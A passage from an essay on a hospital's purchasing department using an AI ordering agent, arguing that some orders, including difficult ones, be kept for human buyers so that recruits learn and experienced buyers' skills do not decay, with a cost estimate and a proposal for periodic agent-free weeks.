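The benefit also depends on whether the notes supplement human practice or replace it. A store that helps recruits learn faster adds to the hospital's know-how. If the hospital uses the store as a reason not to recruit, it has the same notes but fewer people who can spot errors in them.

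### Keeping some work for people

David and Brachet point out that the two kinds of loss have different remedies. Better pay or working conditions can reduce turnover, while refresher training and fewer long breaks from practice can slow skill decay. The hospital could slow skill decay by reserving some orders for people.

Suppose the hospital handles 20,000 orders a year and keeps 2,000 of them for buyers. At ten minutes and $5 of staff time each, this costs about $10,000 a year. The reserved orders should include difficult ones. The supermarket apprentices at the wrapping machine had plenty of work but couldn't see the meat being cut, and a trainee who only approves the agent's drafts would be in much the same position. She would learn more by deciding what to order before she sees the agent's draft, then discussing the differences with a senior buyer. This would give her the kind of difficult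 work that Beane's successful trainees sought out, with the supervision they often lacked.

Twice a year, the hospital could also have every buyer work for a week without the agent and compare each buyer's error rate with earlier ones. A buyer whose skill has declined can probably recover it with practice, as the surgeons did. A recruit who has only worked with the agent has no earlier skill to recover, so she should get the reserved orders first.
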